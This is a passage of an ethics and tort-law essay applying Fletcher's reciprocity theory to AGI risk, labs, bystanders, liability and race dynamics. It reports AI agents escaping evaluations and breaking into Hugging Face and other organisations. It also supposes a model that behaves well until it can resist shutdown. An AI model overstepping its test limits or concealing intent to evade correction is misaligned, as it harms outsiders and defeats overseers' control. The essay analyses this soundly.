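The risks may not be independent. If all the models rely on the same safety method, and there is a 2% chance that the method is fatally flawed, then 35 releases might carry little more risk than one. But later models are more capable, so each could be more dangerous than the last. Aaronson can also reply that he was describing the whole bargain, in which humanity takes the risk once and gets all the answers. Häggström's objection would then apply only to people who accept a new 2% risk for every model. It would be safer to treat 2% as the limit for all releases combined. For 35 independent releases, the risk from each would then have to be below about 1 in 1,700.

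Häggström does not name a limit of his own, but he rejects a limit of zero because even crossing the street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster. He also considers a one-in-a-million chance that a model kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, that means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. About as many people die on the world's roads in just two and a half days. He does not treat this calculation as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms. He is surer that the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages, is far too high, and that developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before they release it.

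Very strict limits also have drawbacks. Aaronson argues that the campaigners who made nuclear power so expensive in the 1970s and 1980s forced the world to burn more fossil fuel, and so helped to cause climate change. Mandel adds that too much caution could stop people from developing a technology they need to survive some other danger. These are good reasons to count the risks that AI might reduce, but they do not show that those risks are large enough to justify a 2% risk. If a few more years of research would make AGI much safer, they support waiting rather than building now.

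### Many accidents and a single catastrophe

Road deaths come from many mostly separate crashes, so the statistics are reliable. If each death were independent of the others, chance alone would typically move the yearly total by about 1,000, or less than 0.1%. Researchers could detect the effect of a new law that cut deaths by 1%, or 11,600 a year. Insurers can set premiums because the statistics are this reliable.

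People can correct their mistakes because the evidence keeps coming in. They have learned, for example, that a safe helmet reduces a motorcyclist's risk of dying in a crash more than sixfold. According to iRAP's *WHO new data*, road deaths fell by 9% between 2011 and 2025, even though the world gained more than a billion vehicles.

An existential catastrophe would happen once and affect everybody, so nobody could study it afterwards and change the rules. People could also learn little from the years before it about how likely it was. Even if the risk were 2% a year, there would be an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and someone looking back might easily think the risk had been negligible.

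Engineers can estimate how often a chemical plant will explode, even if none like it has exploded before, by combining the failure rates of its pumps, valves and alarms. They cannot yet do this for AGI, because nobody has measured how often an AI system more capable than its makers acquires the wrong goals. Mandel calls this an extreme version of the reference class problem, which Simons raised about accident statistics. In Karger's study, forecasters disagreed more about AI than about nuclear war, disease or climate change, and the AI experts disagreed most among themselves.

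A developer therefore cannot claim to meet HSE's limits just by citing a figure below them, because HSE requires a proper assessment first. When evidence is missing, its inspectors work from credible scenarios of what could go wrong. For instance, they may assume that a suspect chemical causes cancer until someone shows that it does not.

### Whether early harms give enough warning

A good reply is that AI has so far caused harm much as cars do. Systems give bad advice, help with fraud or break things they were supposed to fix. These failures are frequent and mostly small, and developers can often correct them in the next version. If people lose control of AI gradually, smaller incidents should come first and supply the missing data.

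Aaronson made an argument of this kind in February 2023, when he believed that ChatGPT had not killed anyone. He suggested that curiosity should outweigh fear until AI did at least 0.001% of the harm that people accept from products such as cars and power saws. For cars alone, that would be about 12 deaths a year at the 2025 rate. He also worried that if people called every rude or mistaken answer a dangerous failure, the public would stop listening before a serious failure occurred.

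The reply works well for harms that grow along with their causes. If AI-assisted fraud doubles, banks will notice and can respond. It works less well if the worst failures become possible only once a system can get around its overseers. A weak system that tries to resist shutdown will fail, and its developers can retrain it. But they may only have taught it not to try when it would fail. A strong system that behaved well for that reason would have a clean record until it could resist successfully. Developers can also be slow to learn what a system can do. Häggström points out that people kept discovering new abilities in frontier models for many months after GPT-4's release in 2023.

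Road safety also shows how slowly people can respond to clear evidence. American officials count road deaths every year, and the dangers of speeding and drunk driving are well known. Deaths nevertheless rose during the past decade, to more than 43,000 in 2021, before they began to fall. American drivers still kill more pedestrians than they did before the pandemic, AgriNews reports, despite three years of improvement. A country can survive a decade of getting road safety wrong, but early warnings about AGI would help only if people acted on them before the systems became too capable to correct.

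## Who imposes AGI risk on whom

Limiting the size of a risk does not determine who imposes it on whom. This is easy to overlook with driving, because many of the people endangered by cars also drive them. With AGI, a few companies create a risk that everyone faces. Fletcher's test compares two parties at a time, so the same project can impose a reciprocal risk on one person and a nonreciprocal risk on another.

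### Two labs and a bystander

Suppose labs A and B are both building AGI, and each project has an independent 1% chance of killing everyone. C is a bystander who builds nothing. The chance that at least one of the projects kills everyone is

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%.

A and B, who run AGI labs, and C, who does not, are all equally likely to die. But A imposes a 1% risk on B and C, B imposes a 1% risk on A and C, and C imposes no risk on anyone. The risks between A and B are therefore reciprocal, while the risks they impose on C are nonreciprocal.

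These figures assume that the labs fail independently. If both relied on the same flawed safety method, their projects might fail together, and each lab could say that the other would have killed C anyway. This is a poor defence, because when two gunmen shoot the same victim at the same moment, neither is excused by the other's shot. It seems best to measure the risk a lab imposes by the danger its project would create on its own.

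### Equal security or matched risks

Fletcher states his theory in two ways: as a right to equal security, and as a rule for deciding cases by comparing the risks that two people impose on each other. Both give the same result for careful drivers, since people who endanger each other equally are also equally safe. They give different results in the example of the labs. A, B and C are equally secure, so C has no complaint under the right to equal security. Under the rule for deciding cases, C has a complaint against each lab, but the labs have none against each other.

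Fletcher's principle is about having as much security as possible, not only equal security, but using this to defend C's complaint raises two problems. On this reading, C can object because everyone's risk would fall from 1.99% to zero, and still be equal, if both labs stopped. But everyone would also be equally safer if nobody drove, so the reading leads back to the problem of paralysis. It would also give A the same complaint as C, even though A creates half the danger.

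The rule for cases seems a better guide to who can complain about whom. Suppose A's directors have a shelter in which they would survive any catastrophe. They are safer than C, which violates equal security. Demolishing the shelter would restore equality without making C any safer, so it is hard to see why C should then have less to complain about. Fletcher's argument about mutual risks also favours the rule. Strict liability between two equally dangerous mill owners only swaps one risk for another, because each expects to owe as much as it receives. C would never owe A anything, so making A liable for the danger to C is not a swap.

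Under this rule, C would lose the complaint against A and B by opening a third lab with its own 1% risk, even though the danger to C would rise to 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. A and B could also each raise their risk to 10% and still be even with each other. Matching risks shows only that neither party can complain about the danger from the other, so somebody still has to decide how much total danger is acceptable.

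### The defence that developers would die too

An AGI catastrophe would also kill the people who build AGI, but sharing the danger does not mean that anyone else imposes a similar danger on them. A pilot who lives under the flight path of their own plane is in the same position.

The defence has some value as evidence. Developers who expect to die if they are wrong probably believe that the risk is small, and they have a reason to be careful. But that reason is much too weak, because a director who cares only about their own survival will count a 1% chance of extinction as 0.01 expected deaths, when the true figure is about 82 million. The director may also become rich or famous if the project succeeds. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 forum post, argues that people may stake their own lives on a bet that could make them a fortune, but that others can object when the bet includes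 their lives too.

### Labs and countries

Real labs are unlikely to be as evenly matched as A and B. If one lab's project has a 3% chance of killing everyone and another's has a 0.5% chance, the first imposes six times as much risk as it receives. The more careful lab then has a complaint, even though it is also building AGI. A lab might excuse the risk it imposes by saying that it builds AGI only because its rivals will, but this doesn't make the risk any smaller.

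The United States and China look like a reciprocal pair, because companies in each country endanger people in the other. Each government may also fear an AGI that works as its rival intends. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that a democracy and an autocracy would each dread a world run by the other's AGI. If the two countries' projects are about equally advanced, this second danger is also roughly mutual.

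But this balance holds between governments, and perhaps between companies. It doesn't hold between people. A retired teacher in Chengdu does nothing to endanger a farmer in Ohio, yet both face the danger from labs in both countries. Treating each nation as a single party hides this, much as comparing crop dusters only with other crop dusters hides the danger to everyone else. Two duellists in a crowded street impose reciprocal risks on each other, but the crowd has agreed to nothing and isn't shooting back. (People in countries with no AI labs are in the crowd whether we count by person or by nation.)

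### Paying users

Users of AI are harder to classify than bystanders, because their money helps pay for the next model. Suppose a lab with a 1% chance of killing everyone has a billion users, and we divide responsibility for the risk equally among them. Each user's share is a one-in-100-billion chance of killing everyone. That is ten times the risk that a driver in the earlier example imposed on any one person in a year. Because the lab's risk falls on everyone in the world, each user's share comes to about 0.08 expected deaths, or one for every 12 users.

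This way of counting probably exaggerates how much users contribute to the risk. If one user cancels a subscription, the lab will almost certainly train the same model anyway, so the risk hardly changes. But if all of them cancelled, the lab might run out of money, so users are not pure bystanders. Still, even on the equal division, the lab imposes a billion times more risk on each user than that user imposes in return.

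Some users also create risks. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines a criminal who uses a model to send malicious software to far more people than before. The criminal endangers those people directly, and the developer contributes by making the attack easier.

Two proposals from July 2026 differ on who should be liable for harm caused by AI. Keith Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, suggests that the law might make a model's user and the company hosting it jointly liable, so that a victim could recover full damages from either. The model bill summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) exempts users and makes only the developers of the most powerful models strictly liable. Porcaro's approach fits a break-in that a user ordered better,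 while the institute's is better suited to a catastrophe that no user intended or could have prevented.

### Whether AI is common in the way driving is

In American law, an activity must be uncommon to count as abnormally dangerous under the current Restatement. More than a billion people use AI, which might make it seem like an ordinary activity, as driving is. Ramakrishnan expects AI to meet the requirement less clearly as more developers, including foreign ones, learn to build models with dangerous abilities.

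Renee Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, would drop the requirement for AI, partly because people often don't know when they are using it. In a 2023 survey, only 30% of Americans recognised all six everyday uses of AI they were asked about. Henson infers that the public can't have accepted risks from a technology it doesn't notice.

A more direct reply is that widespread use of AI would not make its risk reciprocal, even if everybody knew exactly when they were using it. The risk of driving is reciprocal because each driver helps create it, not because each driver benefits from roads. Many people travel by plane, but being a passenger doesn't create the danger that planes pose to people on the ground. Most people who use AI are like these passengers. The reciprocity test should count who builds frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at any given time,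 and only a handful of companies do that.

Building AGI could become common too. If 100 labs each had an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 1,000 labs, it would be over 99.99%. Driving can be common because one driver's mistake kills a few people at most. At that level of risk per lab, building AGI would very likely kill everyone long before most people took part in it.

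### Non-users and staff

The clearest nonreciprocal risk is the one that developers impose on people who don't use AI. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* emphasises that developers are risking the lives of people who have never owned a computer. Non-users may still impose everyday risks on a lab's staff, for example by driving near them, but those risks are tiny by comparison. Non-users hardly become participants if a lab trained its model on their old blog posts, because the lab made that decision.

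A commenter on the post objects that the basic argument would also apply to industrialisation, or to any technology that changes the world. This is partly right, since early factories imposed one-sided risks on their neighbours, many of whom never owned a share or bought the goods. But under Fletcher's theory this would have been a reason to compensate the neighbours, not to forbid the factories, so the comparison does not make his test absurd. AGI is unusual because its worst outcome would leave nobody to compensate. The commenter also accepts that AI differs from earlier technology in ways that could justify going slower, since it may arrive too fast for laws and institutions to adapt.

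A lab's staff both face the risk and help create it. Suppose lab A has 5,000 employees and we divide its 1% risk equally among them. Each is responsible for a 1-in-500,000 chance of killing everyone, two million times the risk our driver imposes on any one person in a year. The division is crude, because a cook contributes much less than an engineer who trains the model, and a good safety researcher may reduce the risk. But it suggests that the average employee is far closer to the lab's side of the comparison than to the bystander's.

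The usual reasons for allowing workers more risk than the public don't apply to extinction risk. An engineer who resigns from lab A still faces the same 1.99% risk as everyone else, so the salary pays the engineer for helping to create the danger rather than for bearing it. Employees who stay have a weaker complaint against the lab than outsiders do, because they help create the risk.

Ramakrishnan explains that AI companies use their strongest models internally, mainly to speed up their own research, and that serious risks can arise before any release. A lab may therefore impose risk on non-users before anyone can buy its product.

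### Agents that left their test environments

Outsiders have already suffered small harms of this kind. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models, which had been taking part in an evaluation, were responsible. OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Fatimah (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

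ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) describes how the models also got into customers' systems at other AI infrastructure services. Porcaro counts at least four breaches by the end of July. He adds that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it had caused the Hugging Face breach, and that the stolen data, answers to a test of hacking ability, was fairly harmless.

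In a separate incident that summer, an Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. The EU's AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and asked for more. In early December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such incidents. Any fines would punish the companies rather than compensate the organisations their models entered.

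Those organisations seem to have a good claim under Fletcher's test, because they were not running agents that might break into OpenAI or Anthropic. Hugging Face is a slightly harder case because it distributes models whose safeguards users can remove, and somebody could use such a model against OpenAI. But that danger is indirect and probably much smaller than the danger from an advanced model that OpenAI was testing for its ability to hack.

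These incidents show that a lab's testing can harm people who have no part in it. Money can make up for most of this harm, so these are the sort of cases Fletcher designed his test for. The incidents provide little evidence about the chance of extinction. Nobody died, the victims could repair the damage, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

### The dispute over abnormal danger

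American tort scholars disagree about whether such victims should have to prove that a developer was careless. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that they should not. If a neighbour's pet tiger bites off someone's hand, the neighbour must pay, however good the cage was, and Weil would apply the same rule to building powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands.

Weil's main complaint about negligence is that courts ask too narrow a question. When someone runs over a pedestrian in a large SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. He expects courts to be equally narrow about AI, checking whether a company ran the usual tests but not whether it should have built or released the model at all.

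Ramakrishnan, who prefers negligence, thinks this misreads the law. Courts can hold that an activity is too dangerous to carry on, however carefully someone does it. Pennsylvania's highest court, for example, has said that a company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anybody to use. Social norms permit a driver to take a longer route for the scenery, so judges are lenient about it. Ramakrishnan sees no similar norm that permits companies to release AI systems with a significant risk of unpredictable and harmful behaviour.

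He seems right that negligence can apply to the decision to release a model. His contrast with driving also fits the reciprocity test well, although he doesn't draw this conclusion. People may tolerate one another's scenic drives because they take such drives themselves, but hardly anyone outside the labs releases frontier models.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm from their models when much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose people ask a model how much of a common medicine is safe to take. On average, each answer earns the developer one cent, brings other people ten cents' worth of better health, and causes three cents' worth of harm because a few people misuse the information. The answers are worth giving, since each does 11 cents of good and three cents of harm. But under strict liability the developer loses two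 cents on each one, so it has a reason to make the model refuse. Under negligence liability, the developer pays nothing if giving the answers is reasonable, so it lets the model keep answering.

Weil and Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general grant would not help, because the developer would still lose two cents every time the model answered. The subsidy would have to depend on the kind of answer, and no government is likely to price every useful thing a general-purpose model can do. This seems a strong objection to strict liability for everyday uses. It is weaker when a model breaks into a stranger's computer, because developers can usually prevent break-ins without making the model much less useful.

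The objection also raises the question Fletcher asked about the streetcar: why should other people benefit at the expense of an injured bystander? Ramakrishnan partly addresses this. He thinks it would be wrong to burden a victim who has a good claim merely to bring useful information to light, but acceptable to deny some victims compensation if paying them would deprive others of a valuable service. For Fletcher, someone injured by a one-sided risk already has a good claim, so the loss to other people is no reason to refuse it. The two disagree about what makes a claim good, and better evidence about the benefits of AI would not resolve that.

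Weil's position does not depend on reciprocity either. He wants companies to take account of the harm they cause, and this applies equally when one lab harms another. If an agent from lab A damaged lab B's servers, Weil would presumably make A pay without proof of carelessness. Fletcher would require that proof if B's agents posed a similar danger to A. If the agent damaged a bystander's property instead, both would make A pay without it.

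Henson's argument is closer to Fletcher's. Her main example, a hospital algorithm that gave too little help to Black patients, is a weak case for strict liability because, as she concedes, a court might find that its designers should have foreseen the problem. Her comparison with aircraft is better. She cites the 1977 Restatement, which made operators strictly liable for ground damage partly because people below have "no place to hide". That phrase is about being unable to avoid a danger, one of Slavny's considerations, but people under a flight path also do nothing to endanger the plane. Both points apply to people who live in a world with AGI.

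Porcaro argues that even careful developers can't fully remove the risk to computer systems, just as careful blasters can't control every piece of debris. The OpenAI break-ins are an awkward example for him, since he says the company tested an advanced model with few safeguards. If so, the victims could probably win by proving negligence. Ramakrishnan would make this easier by letting a jury infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Porcaro also admits that courts have usually limited strict liability to physical harm, which would exclude most data theft.

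Based on what has been reported, the Future of Life Institute's bill would not cover the break-ins either, because it applies only to catastrophic harm, such as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A drawback is that a company would face strict liability for the harms it is least able to pay for.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% chance of disaster, but the safer release would cause $1 trillion in damage and the more profitable one $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it has some financial reason to do so, because a jury might excuse a company that took more care.

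Weil's solution is to charge companies for near misses. When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen. If insurers can cover at most $10 billion per incident, and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, these damages could make a company take account of harms of up to $10 trillion. With ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion. Weil accepts that nobody can sue over human extinction, and that near misses may be too rare for the method to work.

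This is in effect a charge for imposing a risk, which is where Hurd thought Fletcher's theory should lead. But the money would go to whoever happened to suffer the small harm, even though the larger risk fell on everyone. The charge might deter companies, but it would do little for most of the people they endangered.

*Just Strict Liability* argues that scholars who see tort law as a matter of justice between two parties have never identified the unjust relationship behind "extraordinary" danger. They rely on policy instead, which lets officials treat any activity they favour as ordinary. Reciprocity is one candidate for the missing relationship. A government that wanted to lead the world in AI could still call AI development ordinary, but this would not change how much risk the developers and their neighbours impose on each other.

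If the relationship between the developer and the person harmed matters, a single rule for all AI harms looks unlikely. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue for negligence, strict liability, the law on defective products or new legislation, depending on the application and the type of harm. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice has dealt with the developer and may have misused its product, but if an escaped agent enters a company's servers, that company may never have dealt with the developer.

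### If AI risks are more ordinary

All the figures for labs A and B depend on a real chance that AI kills everyone, which sceptics doubt. Porcaro's case for strict liability doesn't depend on that chance. He is concerned with a world where companies use large models for mundane work and the models occasionally hack infrastructure or scam ordinary people.

If the sceptics are right, most of the danger from AI will come from harms such as fraud, break-ins and bad decisions. The break-ins of 2026 fit this picture fairly well, since people noticed them, stopped them and could repair the damage. On the sceptics' view, reciprocity would be easier to find. Businesses already endanger one another by running insecure computers, which criminals can take over and use to attack others. If nearly all of them also ran AI agents that sometimes went wrong, the risks between them might be about as even as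 those between drivers. Someone who ran no agents would still have a complaint, as a pedestrian does against drivers.

More responsibility would also move from developers to the organisations that use their models. A bank that lets an unreliable agent approve loans endangers its customers, even if another company built the model. Victims could sue over such losses, and the companies responsible could usually pay.

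This is a good account of the harms so far, and a reason not to judge every AI product by the risk of extinction. But the risk to non-users is nonreciprocal even if superintelligence seems unlikely. A one-in-a-million chance that a lab's work kills everyone is still far greater than the risk that a non-user imposes on the lab.

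## What developers know, and whether ignorance or rivalry excuses them

Fletcher recognizes two excuses for imposing a one-sided risk, unavoidable ignorance and compulsion, and traces both to an English case of 1616. AI developers might plead ignorance by saying that nobody knows how dangerous AGI is, or compulsion by saying that their rivals would build it if they stopped.

### Excuses and justifications

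Fletcher's example of ignorance is *Smith v. Lampe* (1933). A man honked his horn in dense fog to warn a tug that seemed to be heading for the shore. The tug's captain was expecting a similar signal to guide him into port, so he steered towards the sound and ran aground. The honking was dangerous, but nobody could have expected the man to know about the signal.

Fletcher's example of compulsion is *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.* (1941). A gunman on the running board was threatening a New York cab driver, who jumped out while the cab was still moving. Fletcher thinks the driver put a nearby crowd of pedestrians in more danger than he could justify, but doubts that we can ask a man to stay in a car with a gun pointed at him.

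A justified act, such as self-defence, is permissible, and others may do the same in similar circumstances. An excused act is wrong, but we cannot fairly blame the person who did it, so a court that excuses someone who killed under duress does not recognise a right to kill.

Victims of a justified risk have no claim to compensation, whereas victims of a risk that was only excused keep their right to it, even though they cannot collect from the excused defendant. Fletcher suggests that a social insurance scheme might give these victims priority. He also remarks that if courts could issue injunctions instantly, one would no doubt want to stop the honking. So even a good excuse for building AGI would not give a developer the right to continue.

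### Estimates from people who build AI

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026) and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His worry is about future systems, and he called the risk from existing models "low" (ZMINA, *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%*, 2026). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", though he was not speaking for the company (Fortune, 2026).

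Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the risk at 10% to 25% in a 2023 interview that Häggström cites. In 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The same article reports that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has put the risk of extinction as high as 20%. None of these figures has a stated time period, and things could go "really, really badly" without human extinction. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

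Sam Altman's best-known remarks on AI risk give no probability. In 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, quotes him as saying "No one knows what happens next". In September 2026 he said that developers were "sailing in unknown waters", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but didn't estimate how likely extinction is. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories.

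Researchers as a whole are less worried than Hubinger. Their median estimate of 5% is for the next 100 years, according to *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*. This looks like half of Hubinger's figure, but the periods are very different. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% a year,

while a 5% chance over 100 years would be about 0.05% a year. Hubinger's estimate is therefore at least 20 times the median. The risk is unlikely to stay constant for a century, so the ratio is rough, but it shows how little a figure means without a period.

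### What the estimates prove

These statements make it very hard for the leading companies to plead ignorance. Developers have identified the harm themselves, unlike the man in the fog, who had no idea that honking could hurt anyone.

Developers might still have an excuse for a harm that nobody had thought of. In a 1942 case from Utah, a company's blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young. The company knew that blasting was dangerous, but the court held that it could not have anticipated this result. A developer might fairly say the same if its AI system caused a similarly strange accident, but it could not say so about human extinction.

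Nobody knows the probability, but that does little to excuse developers either. Someone who thinks the chance of killing everyone is between 1% and 25% is very uncertain about the size of the risk but still aware of it.

Estimates of the probability of doom deserve little trust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". People also use "doom" to mean different things, including extinction, the collapse of civilisation and the loss of human control. Axios suggests that people in a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. He is disputing the size of the risk rather than pleading ignorance, so whether he is right depends on the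 evidence.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of disaster from building AI depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, and is not fixed like the odds in a dice roll. If so, an estimate such as 25% is partly a forecast of how people will behave, including the forecaster. This is another reason to distrust the figure, but it makes ignorance an even weaker excuse, since it means developers believe they can change the risk.

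Some critics think the warnings are a sales technique. They say Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and many people took it for "fear marketing". An insincere warning would not show that its author knew of any danger. But Amodei gave his 10% to 25% estimate three years before the share sale, and Coxon had just given up his job. Coxon also claims that executives sound calmer in public than in private.

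### Whether candour should count against developers

Using these statements against the people who made them could lead other developers to keep quiet. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls it commendable that Amodei speaks so openly about the risks, although he thinks Amodei should not continue without the public's consent. It would be perverse if a company that published its worries ended up worse off than one that hid them.

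Oberdiek's standard mostly avoids this, because it depends on what reasonable care would have revealed, not on what someone has admitted. By that standard, a candid lab and a silent lab with similar models count as knowing the same things. A lab that avoided studying the danger would have no excuse, because it could have studied it.

In practice, a developer might still benefit from staying silent about risks, since a lawyer can prove an admission more easily than a failure to investigate. One remedy is to require every lab to assess the risks of its models, one of the five principles Amodei proposes for AI legislation. Silence would no longer give a lab an advantage if every lab had to put its views on record.

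### The Trinity test

The first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, is a precedent for going ahead despite a known doubt. Häggström quotes a report on whether the atmosphere might ignite, which reached a reassuring conclusion but acknowledged the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" for it.

That report is dated 1946, the year after the test, so the people in charge could not have read it in that form beforehand, though it may record doubts they already had. Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. In 2023 the company concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own. It added that more research was needed, and released the model.

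Checking for a danger is better than ignoring it, but someone who has checked and still has doubts can no longer claim ignorance. The physicists had one advantage over AI developers, because whether the atmosphere could burn was a fixed fact about nature that better calculations could settle. How an AGI behaves depends partly on training choices its developers have not yet made.

The physicists could also cite the war as an excuse, though fear of a German bomb had started the project, and Germany had surrendered more than two months before the test.

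### Rivalry as compulsion

AI developers now use rivalry as their main defence. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that not building AI might simply leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Downes (2026), in a commentary in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, relays Anthropic's view that one lab pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing.

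The excuse of rivalry looks weak beside *Cordas*. The driver might have died within seconds if he had stayed in the cab, and jumping got him away from the gunman. A lab that stops may lose its customers and even its business, but nobody is threatening to kill its staff if it does. Racing does not protect them either, because a catastrophe would kill them whichever company caused it.

Governments may have a better claim to be under threat, since a rival with AGI might be able to dominate them. Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. He accepts that companies race partly because they believe someone else will build AGI, but says this does not excuse them.

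### The suicide region

A mathematical model gives the compulsion argument its most precise form. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a revision of a paper from December 2025, imagines two countries racing to deploy AGI. The leader, which deploys first, pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the leader gets its whole value, *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe and each country loses *D*. If the follower gets nothing from a safe AGI, the expected payoffs are

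leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is therefore better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, is worth 500 and costs 90 to deploy, and each country would lose 9,000 in a catastrophe. The leader expects 450 − 900 − 90 = −540, and the follower expects −900. Both countries would rather lead than follow, although even the leader expects to end up worse off than without AGI. Tan calls this the "suicide region". With the other figures unchanged, it covers AGI values between 100 and 1,100. Below 100, leading is not worth the deployment cost. Above 1,100, the leader expects to gain even after accounting for the risk of catastrophe.

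If the harm from a catastrophe doubles to 18,000, no country is deterred from racing, and the range in which countries race towards an expected loss widens. Its lower limit stays at 100, but its upper limit rises to 2,100.

Each country has more reason to lead if it thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose one believes that its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe but the other's has only 80%. It would now expect to lose 1,800 by following but only 990 by leading, even if AGI were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AGI may have the strongest reason to build it first.

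The labs' history fits this part of the model fairly well. According to Häggström, OpenAI was founded partly because its founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI in the same way. At most one of these groups can have been right in believing it was the safest.

### What the model leaves out

The comparison between leading and following omits the possibility that nobody deploys. In the example, both countries would then get zero, which is better than −540. A country that could trust its rival to hold back would do best by holding back too.

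Tan rules this out by assuming that the race has already begun and that the rival will deploy if it can. In the model, more safety research makes AGI safer, but waiting doesn't protect a country, because its rival deploys instead at the same level of risk. Tan contrasts this with a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which each country chooses whether to race at all. In that model, both can stably hold back if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of going first.

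Which model is closer to the truth probably depends on whether countries can check what their rivals are doing. Tan thinks reliable inspections would relieve the pressure while both sides were far from AGI, but a country that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system. The result also relies on the winner taking nearly all the value. If the two countries split it equally, neither would gain by deploying first.

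Even where the model applies, it shows only that racing is rational for the racers. It has two players and counts only their losses, so it leaves out the bystander C, who faces the risk from both labs and imposes none. C can accept that each lab is responding sensibly to the other and still object to what they are doing.

The model also gives governments a reason to intervene. Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the incentives unchanged, and suggests requiring developers to deposit a large sum that they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without independent safety certification. Nobody could pay the model's full deposit, which is twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller one would still make countries or companies more reluctant to deploy. A lab that says it cannot stop unless its rivals do should therefore support rules that require all of them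 to stop.

### Danger that developers helped create

Fletcher notes that someone who created an emergency cannot use it as an excuse. If the cab driver had given the gunman the gun, knowing what the gunman planned to do with it, we would have less sympathy for the driver when he jumped.

No single lab created the race to AGI, but the founders of a new lab choose to join it, and a successful lab puts more pressure on the others. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Fletcher observes that excuses seldom arise for blasting or crop dusting because people usually take up such work voluntarily and know its risks. The founders of AI labs are more like these people than like someone forced to act at gunpoint.

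Amodei replies that Anthropic has made its rivals safer through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If such effects outweigh Anthropic's acceleration of the race, joining it was justified and needs no excuse. But that justification requires evidence that the world is safer with Anthropic in it, and his examples do not measure the acceleration.

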